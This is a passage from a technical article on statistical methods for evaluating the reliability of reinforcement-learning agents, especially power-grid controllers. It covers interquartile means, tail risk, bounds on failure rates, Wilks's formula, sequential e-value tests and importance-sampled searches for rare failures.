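The study also found that the choice of which evaluation to report can affect scores more than the choice of algorithm. The published result for the CURL algorithm used the best of ten evaluations during training, not the performance at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the same rule to DER, its scores rose far above CURL's. Zetto and colleagues also averaged the best points from training, so the survival figure they reported for their grid agent may be too high.

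### Performance profiles and the optimality gap

Agarwal and colleagues did not intend the IQM to stand alone. They also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows what share of runs scored above each possible value $\tau$. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, the profile is

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

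The term $\mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$ is 1 if the score is above $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The curve has the same form as a survival curve, with score in place of time. For the weekly scores, A's profile stays at 100% up to a score of 80 and then drops to zero. B's drops to 95% at a score of 4 because of the five blackouts, and stays there until 84. A's curve is higher between 4 and 80 and B's is higher between 80 and 84, so neither agent is better at every level. The area under each curve is the mean, which is 80 for both.

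The Atari profiles used scores that were already averaged over episodes, but Agarwal and colleagues note that a profile of single-episode returns can help measure reliability, even on one task. A safety test needs the single-episode profile. If failures are very rare, the step they produce in the curve may be too small to see, so the evaluator should print the number of failures next to the curve or plot the share of failures on a logarithmic scale.

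The optimality gap is a single number that measures how far the results fall short of a target $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{OG}_\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\gamma - x_i,\, 0)$$

Scores above the target count as zero shortfall, so they don't offset scores below it. With a target of 80, A's gap is zero. B's gap is 3.8 because five of its 100 weeks each fall 76 points short, and the extra four points in its ordinary weeks don't reduce it.

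The gap depends on the target. With a target of 84, both agents have a gap of 4. No score exceeds that target, so the gap is the target minus the mean and again doesn't show B's blackouts. For a safety test, the target should therefore be the lowest acceptable score, not the best possible one. Even then, the gap is an average and doesn't show how the shortfall is distributed. An agent that scores 76.2 every week also has a gap of 3.8 but never causes a blackout.

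The appendix to the Atari study suggests the mean of the worst 25% of runs, or CVaR with a 25% tail, for readers who care most about the hardest tasks. For weekly scores, this is 80 for A and 68 for B. The study also recommends the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a random result from one algorithm beats a random result from another on the same task. This measure favors B, which would beat A 95% of the time, because it ignores the size of each win or loss.

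When Agarwal and colleagues re-examined published Atari results, the ranking of the algorithms changed with the measure. Recent algorithms had higher typical scores, but the optimality gap suggested that they did worse on games where they were below human level. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* also concludes that which algorithm appears best depends materially on the metric, and it reports the IQM and the optimality gap together.

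### Collapsed runs and missing tasks

*SUN*, a 2026 study of exploration methods, shows what trimming can remove. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues trained agents to visit as much of an environment as possible without any reward. They compared seven methods across 13 environments, with 20 seeds in each environment. One measure was coverage, the share of the environment the agent had visited, averaged over the training period.

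One version of Yang and colleagues' method adds two signals, how new a goal is and how easily the agent can reach it, while the main version multiplies them. The additive version had the second-highest interquartile mean (IQM), 0.841, close to the main version's 0.860, but ranked only fifth by median coverage. Yang and colleagues explain that it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and that the IQM excludes those seeds. They see this as a reason to use the IQM, since it measures typical performance without the influence of either tail. They also publish the mean and standard deviation for every environment, so readers can still find the collapses.

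The median reflected failures that the IQM did not, even though a median can ignore a larger share of the results. This happened because the median here is the middle value of 13 environment averages, and a collapsed seed lowers its environment's average. Whether that changes the median is largely luck. In a maze called PointMaze-H, the additive version's average coverage was 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the main version. That moved the maze from the upper half of the 13 averages to the lower half, which reduced the median from about 0.87 to 0.83. In AntMaze-H, coverage was only 0.09, compared with 0.32, but this maze had the lowest average anyway, so the collapse there had no effect on the median.

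Lim, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the interquartile mean (IQM) tends to drop whole tasks instead of unusual runs, because scores differ much more between games than between seeds. In their Atari 100k data, almost all runs of *Boxing*, *Crazy Climber* and *Krull* were in the highest quarter of scores, and almost all runs of *Private Eye*, *Seaquest* and *Freeway* were in the lowest. An algorithm could get much worse at the last three games without any change in its IQM.

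Lim and colleagues noticed this because the agent with the highest mean score, 1.46 times the human level, did worst of the agents they compared on the 13 games where such agents usually trail humans. They propose averaging the two groups of games separately and taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. If the group averages are 1 and 10, the harmonic mean is 1.8, while the ordinary mean is 5.5. Their own agent ranks first on the new measure but second on the ordinary mean, which is a reason for some caution about the new measure, but their objection to the IQM doesn't depend on it.

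The exploration study supports the objection. Its 13 environments and 20 seeds give 260 scores per method, so the IQM drops the lowest 65. The main version's average coverage was 0.32 in AntMaze-H, 0.57 in an easier version of that maze and 0.62 in a moon-landing simulation, with little variation between seeds. The 60 runs from these three environments must make up most of the lowest quarter. The IQM would have been the same even if every AntMaze-H run had scored zero.

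In a grid test, the tasks are the test weeks. Lehna and colleagues tested each agent with 20 seeds in each of 52 weeks, so an IQM of all an agent's weekly scores would drop the lowest 260, equal to 13 weeks of scores. They found the winter months more critical than the rest of the year, so much of the dropped quarter would probably come from winter, when an operator most needs to know how the agent performs.

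### A repeatable average on the power grid

Lehna and colleagues reported medians and quartiles of the L2RPN score across seeds, rather than the IQM. Their best agent had a median of 40.4 and quartiles of 39.4 and 43.7. The quartiles are close together, but the agent's median run reached the end of only 17 of the 52 weeks.

The range is narrow because each of the 20 scores is an average over the same 52 weeks. Differences between weeks therefore don't widen the range, and lucky successes in some weeks often offset unlucky failures in others.

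The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much variation the averaging hides. The 52-week averages had a standard deviation of 3.0 across seeds. If luck affects each week independently, the standard deviation for a single week would be larger by a factor of the square root of 52, or about 7.2, which gives about 22 points. An operator runs the agent for one week at a time and is exposed to this variation, as well as to the differences between easy and hard weeks.

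The quartiles show that the benchmark average is repeatable. Anyone who reruns the test with new seeds should get a similar score, which is useful for comparing agents. The previous agent's quartiles were 33.5 and 39.8, so its range barely overlaps the new agent's and the improvement is probably real. But an agent with a repeatable average may still not control the grid dependably.

The same study gives two median survival times for its best agent, 1,232 and 1,436 steps, a difference of 17 hours. The lower figure is the median of all 1,040 episodes. For the higher one, Lehna and colleagues took the median of each week's 20 runs and then the median of those 52 medians. They explain that the second method is less affected by outliers.

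A small example shows how the order of the calculation matters. Suppose an agent runs each of three weeks with three seeds:

| | Steps survived with each seed | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 200, 1,500, 1,600 | 1,500 |
| Week 2 | 300, 1,400, 2,016 | 1,400 |
| Week 3 | 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

The median of the three weekly medians is 1,400 steps, but the median of all nine episodes is 300. The weekly medians leave out the early failures in the first two weeks, and taking the median of those medians removes the effect of the third week.

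A median of medians can therefore hide more failures than an ordinary median. With 52 weeks and 20 seeds, there are 1,040 episodes, but the median of medians can depend on as few as 11 runs in each of 27 weeks, or 297 episodes. The other 743 (71%) could all fail in the first five minutes without lowering it, compared with 519 for an ordinary median.

Neither median shows how often the agent completed a week. A week counts toward the 17 if the agent survives it in more than half of its runs, so that count is not a completion rate either. Two older agents both had a count of 12, although their average scores were 37.1 and 33.1. Based on the reported figures, the best agent's completion rate could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. In the later study of 39,635 grid failures, which used different weeks, the Topology agent completed 31%. A count of completed episodes would have given the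 completion rate for the original test.

### Spread across training runs

The 20 seeds in the grid study were test seeds. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) instead studied variation across training runs. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all episodes, including those early in training, so the results describe the learning process rather than the safety of a finished policy.

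The scores differed significantly from a bell curve in about 68% of the results, according to a statistical test. Some distributions had a long tail, and others had two peaks. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored around zero. The band of one standard deviation around the mean, which many papers plot, included none of these failed runs.

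This isn't a peculiarity of the pendulum. Suppose a share $p$ of runs scores 0 and the rest score $s$. The mean is $(1-p)s$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the lower edge of the band is

$$s\left[(1-p) - \sqrt{p(1-p)}\right]$$

The lower edge of the band is above zero whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. With 30% failures, it is at 0.24$s$. A reader who takes the band for the range of likely results would conclude that the agent learned something in every run. For agent B, the band runs from 62.6 to 97.4, far above the blackout score of 4.

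Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores on the task:

$$\text{IPR-90} = \frac{q_{0.95} - q_{0.05}}{M - m}$$

Here $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ are the 5% and 95% quantiles, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest possible scores. If the limits aren't known, the researchers use the lowest and highest returns in their experiments. The range from $q_{0.05}$ to $q_{0.95}$ would include the failed pendulum runs and covers much more of the distribution than the IQR, but it still leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The distance is 80 points for B with five blackouts but zero with four. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that they chose 90% as a practical compromise, without a theoretical basis.

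A small spread can also result from consistent failure. One comparison of PPO and SAC with two algorithms that plan ahead, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, excluded 27 of 48 tasks from its main analysis of spread. On each of those tasks, at least one algorithm scored below 200 out of 1,000 even in its 95th-percentile run, and it would have looked very consistent because its scores were all low. On the remaining 21 tasks, TD-MPC had the smallest average spread, at 12% of the scale, compared with 18% for TD-MPC2, 20% for SAC and 29% for PPO. But TD-MPC stayed below 200 on 17 of the 48 tasks.

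Two algorithms can also have a similar spread but perform at very different levels. Across five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow had average spreads of 17% and 14%, but Rainbow's 5% quantile averaged 49% of the scale, above DQN's 95% quantile of 28%. A measure of spread is therefore useful only alongside the quantiles, and for safety the lower quantile matters most.

The learning curves in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) show the IQM across runs, calculated separately at each time step. Suppose eight runs each collapse once, at different times. At any moment, at most one run has a score near zero, and trimming removes the two lowest scores. The curve would show steady learning even though every run had collapsed. The drawdown that Chan and colleagues use would reveal all eight collapses, because they calculate it within each run. Tanaka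 and Mahmood solve this by plotting every run faintly and highlighting the actual curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

### Spread and uncertainty

Papers often include a shaded band around a result without making clear whether it shows spread or uncertainty. Spread is how much individual results differ. Uncertainty is how far the calculated average, median or IQM may be from the value that an unlimited number of runs would give. A 95% confidence interval measures uncertainty, and its width shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. An IQR measures spread, so it approaches a fixed value as runs are added.

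For the best grid agent's average score over 20 seeds, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.4 points either way, assuming roughly normal scores. With 2,000 seeds, the estimate of the average would be more precise, and the interval would shrink to about 0.13 points either way. The standard deviation between seeds would still be about 3, and the agent would still usually fail in two thirds of the weeks. A reader who mistook the interval for a measure of reliability would wrongly conclude that the agent had become ten times more reliable.

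Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating intervals with a stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program randomly draws a new set of runs from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and then recalculates the IQM for all tasks together. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. In their tests, the method worked well with ten runs per task, but the intervals were too narrow with three runs.

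Even a well-calculated interval describes only its own statistic. In the exploration study, the additive version's IQM of 0.841 had a 95% interval from 0.836 to 0.846, although the standard deviation of its scores in AntMaze-H was larger than their mean. The interval is narrow because the IQM leaves out most of the scores from that maze, and it does not reflect the collapses there.

An interval also depends on what the evaluator allows to vary. The usual bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed, so it estimates how the result would change if someone repeated the runs on the same tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues drew the tasks at random too, their intervals became much wider. For the grid agent, the 20 seeds show how precisely the study measured the average for those 52 weeks. An operator predicting the agent's average in other weeks would have to resample the weeks too, and would get a wider interval.

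## How many episodes a tail estimate needs

An agent that fails in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of completing a 20-episode test without failing. Operators often worry about much rarer failures. The number of episodes therefore limits what a test can establish about the tail, whichever statistic the evaluator reports.

### Bounds on the failure rate

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, this result has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

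$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

With no failures in 100 episodes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. An operator who tolerates one blackout in 10,000 weeks would need about 30,000 weeks without one, or 575 years of grid operation, unless the evaluator uses a method that steers the simulation towards failures. An evaluator who always calculates 95% bounds will set them too low in at most 5% of tests, which is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below a particular bound.

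When the test does contain failures, the evaluator can calculate an exact Clopper-Pearson interval for the failure rate. Agent B blacked out the grid in five of its 100 test weeks. The lower end of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which five or more blackouts would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which five or fewer would. The interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so B might cause a blackout about every nine weeks on average, or only every 61. With 50 blackouts in 1,000 weeks, the interval would narrow to between 3.7% and 6.5%.

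The same calculation helps plan an acceptance test. Each row of the table describes a test that an agent with a failure rate of 5% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Episodes | Failures allowed | Chance that an agent with a 2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 63% |

The shortest test rejects most agents that fail in 2% of their episodes, even though they are well within the requirement. The evaluator must choose a row in advance, because starting with 59 episodes and extending the test to 93 and then 124 whenever the agent misses the target would let an agent with a 5% failure rate pass about 9% of the time.

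### Quantiles and Wilks's formula

Evaluators can also calculate confidence intervals for quantiles without knowing the shape of the score distribution. If scores vary continuously, each episode has a probability $\alpha$ of scoring below the quantile $q_\alpha$, so the number of scores below it follows a binomial distribution. The probability that $q_\alpha$ lies between the $j$-th and $k$-th lowest of $n$ scores is

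$$P(x_j \le q_\alpha \le x_k) = \sum_{i=j}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

With 100 episodes, the lowest and tenth-lowest scores enclose the 5% quantile in about 97% of tests. Tied scores can only raise this percentage. For B, those two scores are 4 and 84, so 100 weeks are too few to tell whether its 5% quantile is a blackout or an ordinary week. With 1,000 episodes, the interval would run from about the 37th-lowest score to the 64th-lowest.

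A safety case usually needs only a limit on the bad side. At least one of $n$ scores falls below $q_\alpha$ with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^n$, which reaches 95% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

For the 5% quantile, this gives 59 episodes. An evaluator who takes the worst of 59 independent scores can be 95% confident that at least 95% of future episodes under the same conditions will score no lower. The 1% quantile requires 299 episodes. The same equation applies to a test without failures, because bounding a quantile and bounding a failure rate are equivalent problems.

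Samuel Wilks published the underlying result in 1941. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, traces the question to Walter Shewhart, a founder of statistical quality control, who wanted limits that would contain a stated share of a factory's output. The German company GRS began using Wilks's method for simulations of reactor accidents at the end of the 1980s, and the method is now the usual choice in that field. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives a typical requirement. After a loss of coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. Engineers can test this by running the simulation 59 times with randomly drawn inputs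 and checking that the highest temperature is within the limit.

The method is cautious. On average, only 1.7% of future results (1 in 60) are more extreme than the most extreme of 59, although the target is 5%. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports a test on a bell curve whose true 95% quantile was 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Wilks's method with 59 runs put it at 2.313. Mendizábal Sanz notes that a regulator may welcome the extra margin. But the margin can mislead when evaluating control agents, whose scores often jump from ordinary to disastrous. If an agent has a blackout in 2% of its weeks, its 5% quantile is an ordinary week, but the worst of 59 weeks will be a blackout 70% of the time. Longer tests reduce the problem because the evaluator can use the second-worst of 93 scores or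 the third-worst of 124.

By the same reasoning, the minimum depends strongly on the number of episodes in the test. On average, about 9% of future episodes will score below the minimum of a ten-episode test, 1% below the minimum of 100 episodes and 0.1% below the minimum of 1,000. To compare the minimums of a 1,000-episode test and a 100-episode test, the evaluator can repeatedly draw 100 scores at random from the longer test and average the minimums of those samples.

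### Tolerance intervals

Wilks's limit is a one-sided version of a tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a stated share of all future results with a stated confidence. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017), a paper on medical decision rules, gives the formal condition. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the results, the limits $\ell$ and $u$ must satisfy

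$$\Pr\left[F(u) - F(\ell) \ge \gamma\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the share and $1-\delta$ the confidence. The outer probability covers the luck of the test itself, since another set of runs would give different limits.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend tolerance intervals for showing how much training runs differ. A program sorts the results, uses the binomial distribution to find how many can fall outside the interval, and removes half of them from each end. In one example, they trained the DQN algorithm 50 times and plotted intervals meant to contain 90% of runs, with 95% confidence. With 50 runs, such an interval covers practically the whole range from the worst run to the best. An evaluator with fewer than 46 runs can build one only by assuming a particular shape for the distribution, because even the full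 range is too narrow.

Researchers have used the lower edge of these intervals to compare bad runs. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) varied how many rounds of replay (retraining on stored experience) an agent does at each step. The lower edge was higher with 8 or 32 rounds than with one, which suggests extra replay improved the worst runs as well as the typical ones.

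A two-sided interval takes more runs than a safety claim needs, because it also sets a limit on unusually good results. Covering 95% of results at 95% confidence takes 59 runs with a lower limit alone and 93 with both limits. It takes 146 if the interval must also leave out no more than 2.5% at either end, according to the tables in Mendizábal Sanz.

Tanaka and Mahmood consider tolerance intervals needlessly hard to interpret and prefer the plain range between the 5% and 95% quantiles. For 100 runs, the plain 5% quantile is the fifth-worst score, while the lower tolerance limit at 95% confidence is the second-worst. The plain range is reasonable for describing an experiment but too optimistic for a promise about future runs, because the fifth-worst score lies above the true 5% quantile in about 44% of 100-run tests, compared with 4% for the second-worst.

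### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap only redraws scores from the test, so it can't produce a score worse than the worst one observed. When it is used to estimate the minimum, about 63% of resamples give the observed minimum and the rest give a slightly higher score. The lower end of the confidence interval is therefore the observed minimum, even though another test could easily produce a lower score. Adding episodes doesn't solve this, because that percentage barely changes with sample size.

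If an agent scores 84 in all 100 test weeks, every bootstrap resample is identical, so the interval for its failure rate runs from 0% to 0% and the interval for its 5% CVaR runs from 84 to 84. But the test is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. If those failures were immediate blackouts scoring −100, the true CVaR would be about −25.

Patterson and colleagues found the same weakness in a real experiment. When they trained DQN on a simple navigation task, about 5% of the training runs turned out very badly. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing none of these. In their example all ten runs were good, and four of the methods they tried, including the bootstrap, gave intervals that missed the true average. A more cautious method, based on Bernstein's inequality, gave an interval that included the true average. But its intervals were so wide that detecting a difference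 between two algorithms took as many as 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. They concluded that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task. That seems optimistic, since a sample of 20 runs still has a 36% chance of containing no bad ones.

Statisticians can fix the bootstrap for some statistics by drawing fewer scores in each resample than the test contains, as Agarwal and colleagues did for medians. This can improve the estimate of how much a minimum varies, but it can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the test.

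CVaR is less fragile than the minimum, but it depends on only a few scores. In a large test without many ties, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(q_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores in the tail. Suppose the 5% quantile is 40, the CVaR is 20 and $s$ is 20. The standard error is then about 12.5 points with 100 episodes, and a 95% margin of 5 points either way takes about 2,400. An evaluator can estimate these quantities from a pilot test, but the answer will be too low if the pilot happened to miss the worst failures.

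### Episodes that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the episodes are independent random draws from the conditions the claim covers. The weeks in the 2020 grid competition were hand-picked, so they don't meet this assumption.

Episodes that repeat the same scenario are also not independent. Suppose an agent runs ten randomly chosen weeks 100 times each and never fails. Treating these as 1,000 independent episodes gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. But if some weeks always end in a blackout and the others never do, the test contains only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%.

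Most cases fall between these extremes. If each scenario has $m$ repeats, and a share $\rho$ of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between scenarios, then $n$ episodes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating the average failure rate. With ten scenarios and 100 repeats, 1,000 episodes are worth about 92 if $\rho$ is 0.1 and only about 20 if it is 0.5. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add scenarios before adding repeats.

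The sample size for a claim about a training method is the number of training runs. A thousand episodes from one policy may describe that policy well, but they are a single observation of the method that produced it. If five training runs all produce acceptable policies, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In the pendulum task where Tanaka and Mahmood saw about 30% of PPO runs fail, there would have been a 17% chance of no failures in five runs. Showing at 95% confidence that at least 95% of training runs succeed takes 59 runs without a failure.

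When several policies have each run the same scenarios, the evaluator can resample in a way that respects both sources of variation:

1. Draw as many training runs as the test had, with repeats allowed.
2. Draw a new set of scenarios in the same way, and use it for every training run drawn.
3. Pool all the episodes from those runs and scenarios, and calculate the failure rate or CVaR.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

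An operator who will deploy one finished policy can skip the first step and use only that policy's episodes.

Treating episodes as independent can give a much narrower interval than resampling the training runs. Suppose five separately trained policies each run the same 200 weeks, and four of them fail twice while the fifth fails 42 times. The total is 50 failures in 1,000 episodes, which gives an exact interval of 3.7% to 6.5% if the episodes are independent. Resampling the training runs alone widens it to between about 1% and 13%. Even this interval is rough because it rests on five policies, so the evaluator should also publish each policy's failure count.

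The stratified bootstrap that Agarwal and colleagues recommend would not work here. It draws training runs separately for each task, which suits Atari games because a separately trained agent plays each game. In a grid test, the same policy runs on every week. Drawing separately for each week would mix results from good and bad policies in every resample, and the interval would be almost as narrow as if all episodes were independent.

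### Stopping a test early

Evaluators often want to stop as soon as the result looks clear, but repeated checks raise the error rate, as in the acceptance test that grew from 59 to 124 episodes. A method based on e-values lets them check after every episode without raising the error rate. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) applies this method to a filter that corrects a robot's actions when they seem unsafe.

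Let $r$ be the failure rate that the evaluator wants to rule out, and let $Z_t$ be 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The evidence $E_t$ starts at 1 and changes after each episode:

$$E_t = E_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda\,(r - Z_t)\right], \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The evaluator chooses $\lambda$ before the test. If the true failure rate is $r$ or higher, the evidence can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality (1939) the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as the evidence reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $r$.

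In an example by Trakas and colleagues, $r$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Each success multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55, so 62 successes in a row are enough, and each failure adds about 12 to the number of successes needed. A fixed test would need only 29 successes. Raising $\lambda$ to its maximum also lowers the number to 29, but a single failure then permanently reduces the evidence to zero.

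For a grid agent that must fail in fewer than 5% of weeks, setting $\lambda$ to 0.84 would require 73 weeks without a blackout, compared with 59 in the fixed test. One blackout would raise these to 113 and 93 weeks. In return for the extra weeks, the evaluator can continue after a failure without invalidating the test. A formula in the paper implies that an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass after at most about 123 weeks on average.

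The test doesn't require independent episodes, but without further assumptions it shows only that the risk was below $r$ at some point during the test. This is enough for a frozen policy tested on randomly drawn weeks, because its risk doesn't change, but not for an agent in operation, whose risk can change. In an example with simulated share prices, a limit on daily losses passed the test, but the risk of exceeding it later rose above 5% again. For the robot, Trakas and colleagues therefore assume a known bound on how much the risk can increase and start new tests at regular intervals.

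The method was tested on a simulated robot in a maze. The filter keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in its model of the robot, and the goal was to keep the probability that this margin is too small below 30% at every step. The probability never exceeded that limit in 200 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the share of runs in which it would. Two existing methods exceeded the limit at least once in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, but they aim only to control the average over time.

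Limiting the chance of an insufficient margin to 30% per step gives little assurance about a whole run. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one could reach 97%, though not every such error takes the robot out of the safe region. On a power grid, an agent with a constant risk per step must fail in fewer than about 2.5 of every 100,000 steps to keep the risk of a blackout below 5% over a week (2,016 steps). Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 118,000 steps without a blackout, or 59 weeks, so counting steps instead of episodes doesn't shorten the test.

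## Searching for failures that random testing misses

An agent that fails once in 10,000 weeks will probably pass any practical random test, because confirming such a rate takes about 30,000 weeks without a failure. Evaluators can instead steer the simulation towards conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. Studies often call the outcome of such a test the "worst case", but they also use that phrase for results that support quite different claims.

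### What "worst case" can mean

The worst observed episode is the lowest result in a random sample. It supports a statistical claim about future episodes under the same conditions. For example, the worst of 59 scores can serve as a lower confidence limit for the 5% quantile. Rarer episodes could still be worse, and the sample doesn't show by how much.

The worst-case result for a fixed set is the agent's lowest score across scenarios that the evaluator listed in advance, such as the loss of each single power line. If nothing in the simulation is random, one run per scenario shows whether the agent survives them all; otherwise, each scenario needs repeated runs. The result doesn't cover conditions missing from the list or show how often the listed ones occur.

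Evaluators look for the worst result an adversary can find by running an algorithm that searches for failures. A single failure proves that the agent can fail and gives its developers an episode to replay. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because a better algorithm or a longer search might have found one. The share of searched episodes that end in failure is not the agent's failure rate, because the algorithm picked those episodes for their difficulty.

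There is no contradiction if the same agent completes 1,000 random weeks, collapses after two of 20 single-line outages, and fails in nine out of ten episodes that an adversary designs.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that a guided search can find failures with less testing than random search. They tested agents on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a humanoid robot standing and failed if the robot's head dropped below 0.7 metres. The evaluator could choose each episode's starting condition (the track's shape or the robot's pose) but not the random events that followed.

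A program can learn to predict failures only from examples, and a good agent provides hardly any. The typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 random episodes, after training on roughly 275,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore used failures from the training run itself, when earlier versions of the agent were less reliable. Their search works as follows:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training method added to the actions, and whether the agent failed. Leave out the earliest episodes, when the agent fails very often.
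2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the normal distribution of starting conditions, and pick the one with the highest predicted probability. This costs little because it requires no simulation.
4. Run the finished agent from that starting condition. If it survives, return to step 3.

The table shows the expected number of episodes until the first failure, as the median across five separately trained agents with the range in brackets.

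| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Guided search | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the time to find a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

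A simpler method is to replay the starting conditions that caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle those starting poses but still failed from others.

The predictor is useful only if weaker agents fail in related ways. Its probabilities don't have to be accurate. If, from every pose, the finished agent is 1,000 times less likely to fail than an earlier version, a predictor trained on the earlier version overestimates every probability but still ranks the poses correctly. The method doesn't work if the finished agent fails for new reasons. This could well happen on power grids, where Lehna and colleagues found that passive and active agents mostly failed in different ways. A predictor trained on a passive agent's failures could direct the search to the wrong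 weeks.

### From guided tests to a failure rate

Importance sampling corrects for the deliberate choice of difficult conditions. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of starting condition $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ its density in the test. If $C_t$ is 1 when episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate after $n$ episodes is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

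The ratio $p/q$ is the importance weight. If a condition is ten times as common in the test as in operation, a failure under that condition counts as a tenth of a failure. As long as the test can produce every condition from which the agent can fail, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated tests equals the true failure rate. An inaccurate predictor doesn't change this average, but it can make individual estimates vary widely.

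If $f(x)$ is the probability that the agent fails from condition $x$ and $P$ is the true failure rate, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\int\frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx - P^2\right)$$

Uesato and colleagues prove that this is smallest when the test density is proportional to the original density times the square root of the failure probability:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{\int p(u)\sqrt{f(u)}\,du}$$

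Suppose 98% of a grid's weeks are ordinary, and the agent fails in 0.01% of them. The other 2% are storm weeks, and it fails in 24% of those. The true failure rate is 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.24, or about 0.49%. Multiplying each kind of week's share by the square root of its failure rate gives 0.98 × 0.01 for ordinary weeks and about 0.02 × 0.49 for storm weeks. These are almost equal, so the best test uses half ordinary and half storm weeks. A failure in an ordinary week then has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, and one in a storm week has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04.

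In a test of 1,000 weeks, the evaluator would expect about 120 failures in storm weeks and probably none in ordinary weeks. That gives an estimate of 120 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.48%. The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 1,000 random weeks. Random testing would need 13 to 14 times as many weeks for the same precision.

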